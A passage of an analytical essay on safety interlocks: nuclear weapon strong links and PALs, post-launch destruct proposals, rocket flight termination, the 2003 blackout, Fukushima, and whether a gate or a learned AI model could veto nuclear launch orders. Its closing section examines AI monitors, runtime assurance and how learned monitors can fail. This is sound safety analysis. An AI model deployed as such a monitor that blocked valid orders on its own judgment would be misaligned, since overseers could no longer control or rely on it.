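3. Pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The bomb did not explode because its ready-safe switch was still on "safe". That switch needed a 28-volt signal from the cockpit, and the crew had not sent one.

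Most of the other barriers responded to signs that the crew had dropped the bomb, and the crash produced those signs even though the crew had not decided to drop it. Plummer and Greenwood count this among the main lessons of the period's accidents, which often exposed weapons to the same conditions a real attack would.

The Goldsboro accident was also a common-cause failure. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) reports that in 1958 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate controls had to operate first. Suppose each control had a 1% chance of operating in a crash. If they were independent, all four would operate in one crash in 100 million. But if a crash triggers three of them together, the chance that all four operate is one in 100, because it depends only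 on the fourth.

Eight years after the accident, the Sandia scientist Parker Jones reviewed it in a memo subtitled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-bomb", quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. He found that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) and that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert. In a Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, an engineer remarks that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed. The last switch did, but the film also mentions some 30 incidents in which ready-safe switches had operated inadvertently.

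In 1962, staff at an overseas base found four bombs with their ready-safe switches in the armed position. Stevens reports that it took seven months to find that a loose nut in the aircraft had caused this by connecting an unused heating circuit to an arming line.

The second Goldsboro bomb fell without its parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside. The 1987 review says the bomb's conventional explosive went off, while Plummer and Greenwood say it did not. Their account is more likely, because investigators were able to examine the damaged switch.

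Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to such an accident, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. After the crash, these bombs were kept off alert until it was installed. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that safety modifications reached the weapons on time.

### Strong links and weak links

Goldsboro and later accidents led Sandia to put the parts needed for a nuclear detonation inside a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. A barrier that let nothing through would make the weapon safe but useless, so a device called the strong link provides a controlled way in.

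The old switches responded to 28 volts, which damaged aircraft wiring can easily supply. A strong link responds only to a particular pattern of pulses, often 24 long. With two kinds of pulse there are 2²⁴ possible patterns, so a random one would match about once in 17 million attempts. Since electrical faults are not random, engineers also choose patterns that natural signals are unlikely to resemble.

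Most strong links allow only one attempt. After a wrong pulse the mechanism locks, and no further signal can open or reset it. This strengthens negative control but somewhat weakens positive control, because a valid signal that arrived garbled would also leave the weapon locked.

Weapons with this design generally have two strong links in series, built differently so that one fault is less likely to defeat both. In the first generation, one link responded to a signal of human intent and the other to the weapon's trajectory.

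A long fire could eventually destroy both the strong link and the weak link, so the weak link has to fail first. The weak link is often a capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators and contains material with a low melting point. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, compares this "thermal race" to an ice-cream bar and a steel lock in the same fire. The two links have to be close together so that they are exposed to the same heat. In some early designs they were too far apart, and a local hot spot could have damaged the strong link first.

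The B61-5 bomb became the first weapon with the full design in 1977, according to Sandia. Stevens reports that the Air Force then bypassed part of it because the F-4 aircraft that carried the bomb for NATO could not send the strong link's signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal on the ground, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case, so the bombs stood on alert with one of their two detonation safety features disabled.

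### Arguing for one in a billion

After two more B-52 crashes spread radioactive material at Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968), the Pentagon set numerical limits. They are known as the Walske criteria, after Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the weapon builders. Before a weapon receives its pre-arming signal, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed

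- one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime, in *normal environments*, such as storage and routine transport;
- one in a million per accident, in *abnormal environments*, such as a fire or crash.

A detonation counts if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT. The limits cover malfunctions, not deliberate misuse. Walske wrote in his letter that he expected no increase in development time or cost.

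The National Security Archive describes the standard differently, as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. The two versions are roughly consistent. With 10,000 weapons that each last 30 years, the normal limit allows a risk of about one in three million per year. The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, about one a year, so the accident limit allows roughly one in a million per year.

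No feasible test programme could confirm such figures. By the 3/n rule, showing that the risk is below one in a million requires about three million accident tests without a detonation. The 32 real accidents caused no nuclear explosion, but on their own they show only that the risk was below about 9% per accident. The evidence is weaker still because some of the weapons had no nuclear capsule inserted.

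Engineers instead divide the problem into parts that they can test. In Wolfgang's example, a weapon has three independent barriers, each with at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing. In normal conditions, the chance that all three fail is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

The designers assume that an accident defeats one barrier, leaving two strong links with a combined failure probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Demonstrating one in 1,000 for a single barrier takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is much more practical than demonstrating one in a million directly. If fire threatens the strong links too, the designers rely on the weak link, which must fail before the strong links do.

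The multiplied figure depends heavily on the two strong links failing independently. In the reactor study, about 3% of a driver card's failures would also affect the other card. The same overlap between two strong links would give a joint failure probability of 0.03 × 10⁻³, or 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 30 times the limit. To meet the limit, the overlap would have to be below about 0.1%. Using different mechanisms in the two links helps reduce the overlap, but Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that lack of space sometimes prevents designers from giving each strong link its own independent weak link.

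For older weapons, nobody could make even this kind of argument. According to the National Security Archive, a Sandia review in the 1970s found that nobody could predict when some accident conditions would cause a nuclear detonation, or calculate how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials chose further study and gradual improvement, partly because no accidental detonation had occurred. Sandia's experts found this response disturbing and identified four weapon types that needed urgent attention.

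In 1990, a congressional panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell urged safety improvements across the arsenal. Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998 that the oldest weapons still lacked the new kind of strong link. In 2012, Wolfgang wrote that all modern weapons in the US stockpile followed the principles.

### Locks the military did not want

PALs address a different danger, the use of a working weapon by someone without authority. By 1960 the United States had stationed many weapons on allied territory, and a congressional committee was worried about who really controlled them. Sandia had developed a switch that closed when it received a coded signal, and the nuclear scientist Harold Agnew saw that it could serve as a lock. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for US weapons assigned to NATO.

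Sandia first called the device a "prescribed action link". Stevens reports that the armed services insisted on "permissive" instead, a small change that reflected a bitter argument between civilian and military interests. Some official studies had concluded that guards and other security measures were enough. The early locks also had unreliable batteries and chargers, which gave officers a practical reason to distrust them. Some officers believed civilians had forced the locks on them, and Stevens says the resentment lasted for decades.

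Sandia kept the locks separate from the safety switches, partly because the two should stop blocking at different times. A safety switch should keep its circuit broken as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a wartime target. A lock should release soon after a valid order arrives, so that crews have time to prepare. If one device did both jobs, unlocking a weapon early would also remove its protection against accidents.

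The Nuclear Weapon Archive explains that some permissive action links (PALs) require two codes at nearly the same time, so that no one person can arm the weapon. But a correct code shows only that someone had the code. War on the Rocks points out that US safeguards concentrate on the period before a president authorises any nuclear use, and argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch is greater after a first limited strike.

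Software now provides some of the blocking. The Air Force requires safeguards that make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one, according to the Arms Control Association. This is close to the principle of a veto-only layer, although the safeguards include no check on whether an order is wise.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

A lock cannot restrain people who already have its code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, a land-based long-range missile, claimed that its crews had the code until 1977. Blair (2004) described the missiles' locks as "missing" in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*. In his later account, crews had to set a panel to 00000000 to unlock the missiles, and the panel was already on that setting.

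After press reports revived the claim that the launch code for Minuteman missiles had once been eight zeros, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about it. The Pentagon replied that that code had never been used to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded by citing a 1973 technical manual, under which the code switches "will be set at 00000000" in normal conditions, and the launch checklist, which contains no step for changing them. He also cited an official history from 1977, according to which Strategic Air Command needed to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. From then on, crews had to receive the code in the launch order.

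The manual alone does not prove that the normal setting was also the wartime code. For that, Blair relies on the checklist and former crew members' memories. But the official history strongly supports his point that launch centres held the code themselves before 1977, which matters more than the exact digits.

The change began with an effort to save money by employing fewer Minuteman launch officers. Those who remained would have to go on duty more often, so the Air Force decided to let them nap during their shifts. Because this weakened the two-person rule, it added a real lock to compensate. Blair says that crews had already been sleeping on duty in breach of the rule. The reform thus put a technical barrier in place of a human one that crews had not always maintained.

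Before that, crews also had a cruder barrier. If instruments suggested that a missile was about to launch itself, a security team could park a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. According to Blair, teams did this several times during the Cold War.

Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, agrees with its finding that the perceived need for usable weapons overrode concern for safety.

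### Submarines

The US Navy resisted locks for longer. In 1990 its nuclear weapons still had no PALs and relied on human procedures. Submarines are hard to reach, and an attack might destroy the people who held the codes, so a lock could block a valid order to retaliate. The Navy could also argue that weapons on submarines at sea were much less exposed to theft than those on allied bases.

The Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review called for coded controls on ballistic missile submarines by 1997. These lock the launch system instead of each warhead, and the crew needs a code from outside the submarine to unlock it. This makes it harder for the crew to launch without authorisation, but any order to retaliate must now include the code.

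### Destroying a missile after launch

All of these barriers act before or during launch. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed one that would act afterwards. He pointed to a 1971 agreement that obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon involved in an accident. Neither the missiles nor their warheads carried equipment for doing this in flight.

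Under Frankel's proposal, sensors would report every launch to a control centre. If a launch was unauthorised, the centre would send a destruct code by satellite and tell the target country what was happening. Frankel calculated that a satellite transmitter would need only about 12 watts.

The main objection to a system for destroying missiles in flight is that an enemy could use it against missiles launched on valid orders. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* reports that General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with the right knowledge "dud" the weapons. His command refused to add destruct charges to operational missiles for this reason, although test missiles usually carried them.

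Frankel had two answers. First, an enemy would have almost no chance of guessing the code. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so 100 attempts would give about a one in 43 million chance of success. Second, to guard against stolen codes, leaders who had irrevocably decided on nuclear war could send a separate "disable code" that permanently switched off the destruct system.

The second answer works less well for launch on warning. Frankel wanted to keep the destruct system active in that case because it would give leaders about 20 more minutes to discover a false alarm. No other barrier described here could stop missiles already launched on an authentic but mistaken order. But if the attack were real, an enemy with stolen codes would have the most to gain from using them during those same minutes.

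Leaders might also launch more readily if they thought they could change their minds. Frankel recognised that a president might "play chicken" like this, but doubted it on the evidence of the previous 40 years. If the system recalled 90% of mistaken launches, leaders would have to launch by mistake ten times as often to cancel its benefit. Even a successful recall might come too late if the target country had already seen the missiles and retaliated.

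To convince that country that the danger was over, Frankel considered detonating the warhead in space with a very small nuclear yield, which satellites could detect, because a conventional explosion would be harder to distinguish from a trick. But a safety system that could set off a nuclear warhead would no longer be just a blocking device.

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they disliked the idea, mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. They still tended to prefer it to PALs because it would not stop a commander from firing.

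### Flight termination on space rockets

Space launches have used the same principle for decades. A safety officer on the ground can destroy a rocket that strays towards people. On many rockets, an onboard computer now does this if the rocket's position crosses limits that engineers set before launch. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in 2017.

For launches where a failure could seriously endanger the public, US rules require the flight safety system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, meaning it may fail on no more than about one demand in 1,000. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so engineers also rely on analysis and component tests. The allowed failure rate is 1,000 times the Walske limit for a weapon in an accident.

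That figure measures whether the system works when needed, not how often it destroys a healthy rocket. In a well-known wrongful termination in May 2017, human safety officials ended the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron because misconfigured ground equipment had lost its tracking data, although the rocket was flying normally. The opposite problem arose in April 2023, when SpaceX's Starship went out of control and took about 40 seconds to break up after its automated system fired the destruct charges.

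Launch operators can tolerate some wrongful terminations because they can usually try again after losing a rocket and its cargo. They also choose a clear flight path in advance, so the computer only has to check whether the rocket is still on it. An unauthorised nuclear missile might follow the same path as an authorised one, and a computer could not distinguish them from position data alone.

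## When is stopping not the safe action?

Destroying a stray rocket is safe because planners have kept people out of its path. Disconnecting a power line can be unsafe because the electricity it was carrying moves at once to other lines and may overload them. On 14 August 2003, devices that could only disconnect equipment helped black out much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

### How disconnecting lines spread a blackout

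A *protective relay* measures the voltage and current on a line and opens a circuit breaker when they indicate a short circuit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes the most common kind, which divides voltage by current to find the line's apparent impedance:

Z = V/I.

A short circuit draws a large current and pulls the voltage down, so Z falls. The nearer the fault, the further it falls, which lets the relay estimate distance. The relay has three zones:

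- Zone 1 covers 80% of the line and trips without delay.
- Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, and trips after a short delay.
- Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line and waits longer. It is a backup in case another relay or breaker fails.

Zone 3 has to trip at a higher impedance than zones 1 and 2 to detect distant faults, and the impedance of a heavily loaded line can fall to that level without any fault. Suppose, for illustration, that zone 3 trips when impedance (voltage divided by current) falls below 40% of its usual value. If the current rises to 2.4 times its usual level while the voltage drops by 10%, the impedance falls to 0.9/2.4, or 37.5%, of its usual value, and the relay disconnects a line that has no fault.

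This happened at 16:05:57 on the Sammis-Star line in Ohio. Several other lines had already failed that afternoon, so Sammis-Star was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage. The relay's readings matched those of a distant short circuit. The task force concluded that the relay "operated as it was designed to do".

One trip led to others because each line that disconnected shifted its load onto the rest. Suppose four lines, each able to carry 100 units, share a load of 300 equally, so each carries 75. If one trips, the other three carry 100 each, which is their limit. If a second trips, the remaining two have to carry 150 each, and their relays will soon disconnect them too.

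Three minutes after Sammis-Star, zone 3 relays helped disconnect two more major lines in Ohio. Power flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 to 2,300 megawatts. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The early trips came slowly enough for the grid to settle after each one, but the later ones came too fast for operators to act. Some places had no power for four days, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force put the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

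The trips also protected lines and generators from damage, and by separating regions they helped stop the blackout from spreading further. Most of New England kept its power. But each relay was designed to protect one line, not the whole grid. Automatically cutting off some customers in north-eastern Ohio when the voltage fell might have prevented the later overloads, according to the investigators' modelling.

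### Relays since 2003

After the blackout, utilities reviewed their zone 3 settings, and a mandatory US standard on "relay loadability" followed in 2010. In its basic form, it requires that a relay not trip at 150% of a line's rated current, even if the voltage has dropped to 85% of normal. Since 0.85/1.5 is 0.57, the relay must not trip when impedance falls to 57% of its value at full rated load. This reduces the distance at which the relay can detect faults. The current version of the standard is PRC-023-6, and a guide from March 2025 provides example calculations, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the standards (NERC, 2026).

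Relay errors are still common. A *misoperation* occurs when protection fails to act, acts too slowly or acts when it should not. The official rate is misoperations divided by all protection system operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations in 2024, or 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. Wrong settings and faulty relays were the leading causes. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a rate of 4.3% for the western grid in the last quarter of 2025.

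Most misoperations probably do little wider harm, because another line can take the load. But 34 of the 60 transmission disturbances in 2024 that met NERC's reporting criteria involved a misoperation. The misoperation rate counts missed trips together with spurious ones, and it does not measure how much a trip burdens the rest of the grid.

Customers can cause the same problem by disconnecting. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that twice in 2025, data centres cut their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts on their own initiative. Suddenly losing that much demand unbalances the grid, as losing a large power station does, but with a surplus of power instead of a shortage.

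### Fukushima: a successful shutdown that was not enough

When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as they should. The control rods stopped the chain reaction, but the fission products already in the fuel kept decaying and giving off heat. A common approximation for this *decay heat*, as a share of full power, is

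P/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)],

where t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. After a year of operation, decay heat is about 6% of full power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour, 0.4% after a day and 0.2% after a week.

Two of the three reactors each produced about 2,380 megawatts of heat at full power, so 1% was still 24 megawatts, enough to boil away about 38 tonnes of water an hour. The earthquake had cut the station's outside power, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment. The operators could not keep the reactors cooled, and all three cores melted.

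The trip systems had worked on demand, so the accident would not count as a trip failure in the kind of reliability study described earlier. Without the trip, the cores would have melted much sooner. But a tripped reactor is safe only while something keeps removing the heat.

### When does a safe state last?

These cases differ in how long a system can stay stopped without help, and in whether stopping transfers a burden to something else.

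| Automatic action | What it stops | What danger remains | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking a train | The train's movement | Little, if signals keep other trains away | Nothing urgent |
| Tripping a reactor | The chain reaction | Decay heat | Cooling, for a long time |
| Disconnecting a power line | Damage to that line | The load, now on other lines | Spare capacity or less demand |
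| Blocking a nuclear order | The use of the weapon | None after a false alarm; after a real attack, further attacks and doubt about retaliation | Nothing, or a way to lift the block in time |

Blocking a nuclear order may be safe or unsafe, depending on what prompted the order. If it was a false alarm, the weapons can stay where they are indefinitely, as a stopped train can. If it was a real attack, the enemy's missiles will keep coming, and the block may leave the state unable to retaliate.

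Analysts have written little about machine vetoes, but the dispute over *de-alerting* raises similar questions. De-alerting means changing nuclear forces so that nobody can launch them for hours, days or even months after deciding to. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, describes the dispute as being about two kinds of risk, deliberate nuclear attack and nuclear use by accident or mistake. De-alerting delays every order, whereas a gate would delay only the orders it rejected. None of the writers cited below on de-alerting were discussing such a gate, so applying their arguments to one is an inference.

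### The case that a blocked order is dangerous

Defenders of prompt launch argue that it makes a deliberate attack less likely, because an attacker cannot count on destroying missiles before they leave the ground. Ford reports that US Strategic Command has said the option "complicates an opponent's pre-emptive strike planning". By the same reasoning, a gate that might hold back a launch order would make that planning easier.

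The more serious worry is that an adversary could cause the block, perhaps by corrupting the data the gate checks or by imitating a fault. It would then not have to destroy any missiles to keep them from being fired. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn warned in 1961 that clever tactics could defeat systems built for quick reactions. A gate would also add another target to the US command system, which Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, calls a tempting target because it has to work perfectly in a few minutes.

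Provoking a block would also be dangerous for the attacker. In 2018 the United States threatened to consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command or warning systems. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2018) calls this change unwelcome. The threat might discourage tampering with a gate, but in a crisis officers might mistake an ordinary fault in the gate for the start of an attack. Cimbala, writing in the *Naval War College Review*, argues that leaders who doubt their information systems will feel they have lost control.

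Leaders might also compensate for the gate in advance. They have done something similar before, because they feared that an attack would stop their orders from getting through. From the 1950s to the 1970s, up to seven senior US commanders had authority to use nuclear weapons in defined emergencies without a new decision by the president. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this *pre-delegation*. Its main attraction is that it still works if an enemy cuts communications or kills the president.

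Pre-delegation works only if no technical lock can stop the commander. Feaver and Geers point out that the commander can therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. A government that pre-delegated authority because it distrusted its gate would probably have to let those commanders bypass the gate too.

Giving commanders a way around the gate could cancel its benefit, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the chance of an invalid order from the capital is 1% per decade, and the gate stops 90% of such orders, which cuts the chance of one getting through to 0.1%. The government then gives seven commanders a way around the gate, and each has a 0.2% chance per decade of misusing it. Together they add about 1.4%, which brings the total to about 1.5%, compared with 1% without the gate. The gate reduces the total only if each commander's chance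 of misuse is below about 0.13%.

Delegation could also increase the danger. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that states risk unintended escalation if lower-level commanders can use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

A state could instead put more weapons on alert, or plan to launch sooner. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that doubts about a state's ability to retaliate may lead it to diversify its forces or adopt launch on warning. They discuss doubts that an adversary's AI might create, but a state's own gate could have the same effect. If leaders expected a ten-minute hold, they might also decide ten minutes earlier, with less evidence. All these responses violate the one-way argument's assumption that people upstream behave as before.

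### The case for accepting the delay

Opponents of quick launch emphasise that nobody can undo a mistaken nuclear strike, while a state can often still retaliate after a delay. Some of these opponents strongly supported nuclear deterrence. Ford quotes Richard Perle, then a senior Pentagon official, as saying in 1982 that a president under attack would have too little time to make a good decision. Kahn called reliance on launch on warning basically "irresponsible". He also doubted that it would deter an opponent, who might not believe that a president would act on a warning that could be wrong.

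Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposes a delayed response. The president could order it to begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles, and would cancel it if the warning proved false. The president could still launch immediately if an attack were certain.

| | Launch at once | Do not launch | Order a delayed response |
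|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack is real** | Retaliation | No retaliation | Retaliation some hours later |
| **Warning is false** | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call | Leaders cancel the order |

Winnefeld judges from many exercises that a president would very likely be uncertain in those few minutes. The one remaining risk he sees in his plan is that a false warning and a presidential order could coincide with the loss of either the whole command system or the president, with no successor at hand. He considers that chance minuscule.

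Winnefeld's proposal supports the claim that a delay can be tolerable, but not the use of a gate. Under his plan, forces carry out the response unless someone cancels it. A gate has the opposite default, since it keeps an order blocked until someone lifts the block. If an attack killed everyone who could cancel the response or lift the block, his plan would still produce retaliation and the gate would prevent it. However, a lost cancellation under his plan could start a war, as with the stop orders discussed earlier.

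A further argument is that deterrence can survive some doubt. Suppose an attacker would gain G if the victim did not retaliate and lose L if it did, and that retaliation has a probability of r. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − r)G is greater than rL, which means

r < G/(G + L).

If an attacker would lose 19 times as much from retaliation as it could gain, attacking is worthwhile only if r is below 5%. A gate that permanently blocked one valid order in 100 would reduce r from, say, 95% to about 94%, still far above that threshold. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, said it took only 5% credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians, but 95% to reassure the Europeans. A gate could therefore worry allies even if it blocked far too few orders to encourage an attack.

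Provoked blocks matter much more than accidental ones. By the same calculation, an adversary that could make the gate block 95% of valid orders would reduce r from 95% to 4.75%, and attacking would become worthwhile. The calculation assumes that the attacker would be safe if it did not attack. A leader who believes that war is coming anyway compares striking first with being struck first, and may accept a much higher risk of retaliation.

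### What the two sides disagree about

Let s be the share of valid orders that the gate wrongly blocks, and k the share of those blocked orders that the forces can never carry out afterwards. The chance that the gate defeats retaliation is then

s × k.

People who fear a machine veto expect an enemy to make it block valid orders more often, and they expect many of those orders never to be carried out. People who would accept one think that it can rarely block valid orders and that most of the orders it did block would only be late.

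**Force survivability.** k should be low for submarines at sea, because an enemy that cannot find them cannot destroy them while they wait. If s is 1% and k is 5%, the gate defeats retaliation once in 2,000 valid orders. For missiles in silos under attack, k might be 90%, and with the same s the gate would defeat retaliation about once in 111 valid orders.

However, a surviving submarine is not enough if nobody who can lift the block survives. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued that the command system, not the weapons, was the weakest part of both superpowers' arsenals. According to Ford, he thought damage to the command system would make a well-managed response after a nuclear attack almost impossible. If that is still true, k could be high for submarines too.

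Submarines may also become easier to find. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that AI combined with better sensors could reduce their survivability. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire disagree about how soon this could happen. Vaddi does not think it is close, while McGuire says planners cannot count on hiding submarines even for the next five to ten years, though he still wants to build the new ones. A gate that is tolerable with today's submarines might not stay tolerable for their whole service life.

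**Decision time.** Ford estimates that US leaders would have about 20 minutes between a briefing on a Russian missile attack and its arrival, and that sending and carrying out a launch order would take five to ten of them. By his estimate, that leaves perhaps only ten minutes to decide. A five-minute hold on launching silo-based missiles could use half of that time, and a ten-minute hold all of it.

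This deadline does not apply to submarines, so their commanders could wait through a hold of ten minutes, or even several hours, with little loss. It applies again only if leaders fear that they or their communications will not survive. For a gate on submarine orders, a command system that can outlast the attack is therefore more important than a fast check.

Winnefeld wants adversaries to know about his delayed option, so that they expect retaliation even if they kill the president. A government with a submarine force could probably disclose a gate for a similar reason, as long as it could show that a block would only delay retaliation. Disclosure might even make an adversary less afraid of a mistaken launch.

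Disclosing a gate on silo-based missiles is riskier, because an attacker who knew how long it held an order could time a strike to exploit the delay. Keeping the gate secret would avoid that, since an adversary that did not know about it would not count on it to block a launch. But if the secret leaked, the adversary might think the gate was easier to trigger than it was. Feaver and Geers describe the same trade-off with pre-delegation, where revealing some of the policy helps deterrence but revealing too much helps an enemy defeat it.

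A block that nobody can lift cancels the order for both submarines and silos, so the claim that a delay is recoverable does not apply. A one-hour block would barely affect a submarine force with working communications, but for silo-based missiles facing destruction in 20 minutes it would amount to a refusal. Any surviving missiles could still be fired afterwards, but no planner could be sure how many would survive.

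These tests favour a gate on submarine orders over one on silo-based missiles, but a gate is more useful on silo-based missiles. A false alarm is most dangerous when leaders believe they must launch those missiles quickly or lose them. If they can rely on submarines, they can wait to see whether any warheads land, so they are less likely to give the mistaken order that the gate is supposed to stop.

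Other measures reduce the danger without this conflict. Ford recommends a command system that can survive an attack, along with better missile defences, so that leaders feel less pressure to launch on warning. Lin notes that giving up silo-based missiles would remove the need to launch them on a warning that might be false, though he takes no position on whether to give them up. Winnefeld wants to keep these missiles as insurance against technical failures elsewhere and for the option of an immediate response. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that the right priorities have changed since the Cold War. A command system that could survive an attack would also make a gate less harmful, because someone would survive to lift a mistaken block.

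## Could a learned AI model serve as the monitor?

A monitor could stop an authentic order prompted by a false alarm only if it judged the evidence behind the order, and nobody has written good rules for doing that. A learned model, which gets its behaviour from training examples rather than hand-written rules, might do better. But using one as the monitor would reverse the usual arrangement in runtime assurance, where a simple monitor checks a learned model that engineers distrust.

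### Why engineers keep learned models out of the monitor

Developers of aircraft software must show that it does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Cofer (2020) points out in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a slide deck from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, that engineers cannot show this for a neural network because nothing in its code traces back to a requirement.

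In its demonstration, Collins therefore used conventional monitors to supervise a network that guided a taxiing aircraft by estimating the centreline's position from camera images. The engineers deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. Monitors based on GPS, inertial sensors and ordinary image processing slowed or halted the aircraft when it was likely to stray. A further check, on whether the camera image resembled the training data, only helped the aircraft resume normal running after an intervention.

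The safety proof for runtime assurance holds only if the monitor never accepts an unsafe command. Engineers usually know only a learned monitor's error rate on a set of tests, and a rate of one in 1,000 does not rule out an error on the next order.

Part of the proof can still hold if an order must satisfy both fixed rules and a learned model. The model can then only add blocks, so an order with the wrong code still cannot pass. Suppose the rules pass 10% of invalid orders and block 1% of valid ones, while the model passes 50% and blocks 5%. If their errors are independent, together they pass 5% of invalid orders (0.1 × 0.5) and block about 6% of valid ones (1 − 0.99 × 0.95).

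Adding the model has halved the failures on demand and made spurious trips six times as common. That might be a good trade-off on a railway. For nuclear forces, the proof still covers part of negative control, but positive control now depends on a model that nobody can prove correct.

### Which checks need learning?

A nuclear veto could make several kinds of check, and fixed rules can handle more of them than one might expect.

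| Question about the order | What fixed rules can test | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the code authentic? | All of it | Nothing, unless someone has stolen the code |
| Is the message complete and correctly formatted? | All of it | Nothing |
| Are the weapon and target in approved areas? | All of it, with reliable position data | Whether the approved areas still make sense |
| Does the sender have authority? | Most of it, from a list of office-holders | Who is in charge after an attack on the leadership |
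| Is the warning behind the order real? | Whether different kinds of sensor agree | Conflicting or unfamiliar evidence |
| Is the order lawful? | Whether the target is on a forbidden list | Whether the attack is necessary and proportionate |
| Is the leader of sound mind? | Very little | Almost everything |

A learned model has little to offer in checking codes and formats, because a short program can check them exactly. Using one may also conflict with policy. The US policy statement for fiscal year 2025 lists "the validation of communications from command authorities" among the safeguards that AI should not compromise, although participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought AI could help verify identities and signals.

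A fixed rule can help determine even whether a warning is real. In the 1983 alarm that Petrov handled, satellites indicated missiles but ground radars did not. A rule requiring both would have stopped an order based on that alarm. But waiting for radar adds delay, because radar detects missiles later in their flight than satellites do.

### What a learned monitor might catch

The best argument for a learned monitor is that fixed rules cover only the combinations of evidence that someone foresaw. Engineers could write a rule to flag a report that a warhead has hit a city where telephone traffic is still normal. They could not write one for every conflict of this kind, because a gate with 50 sources of information has 1,225 pairs to compare and 19,600 groups of three.

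Petrov used background knowledge when he reasoned that a real attack would not begin with five missiles. Language models have a great deal of such knowledge, learned from enormous amounts of text. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave models generic crises with the name of a real country filled in. In a sample they reviewed, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Some participants in the 2025 workshop also thought AI could offset human bias.

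A small experiment with weather warnings shows both the promise and the risk of using a learned model as a monitor. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) used alerts issued by the US National Weather Service to test a language model that advises people how to prepare for storms. The ten tsunami warnings in an early version of the test set were all test broadcasts that the software had stored as real warnings. The researcher discovered the error while reading an answer in which the model had correctly treated one of them as a test.

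The same confusion occurred in nuclear warning in November 1979, when a training scenario on US warning computers looked like a Soviet attack. In the weather study, the model exposed a gap that the programmer had missed, but the remedy was a fixed rule that discards any alert whose status is not "Actual" and does so every time, which the model might not.

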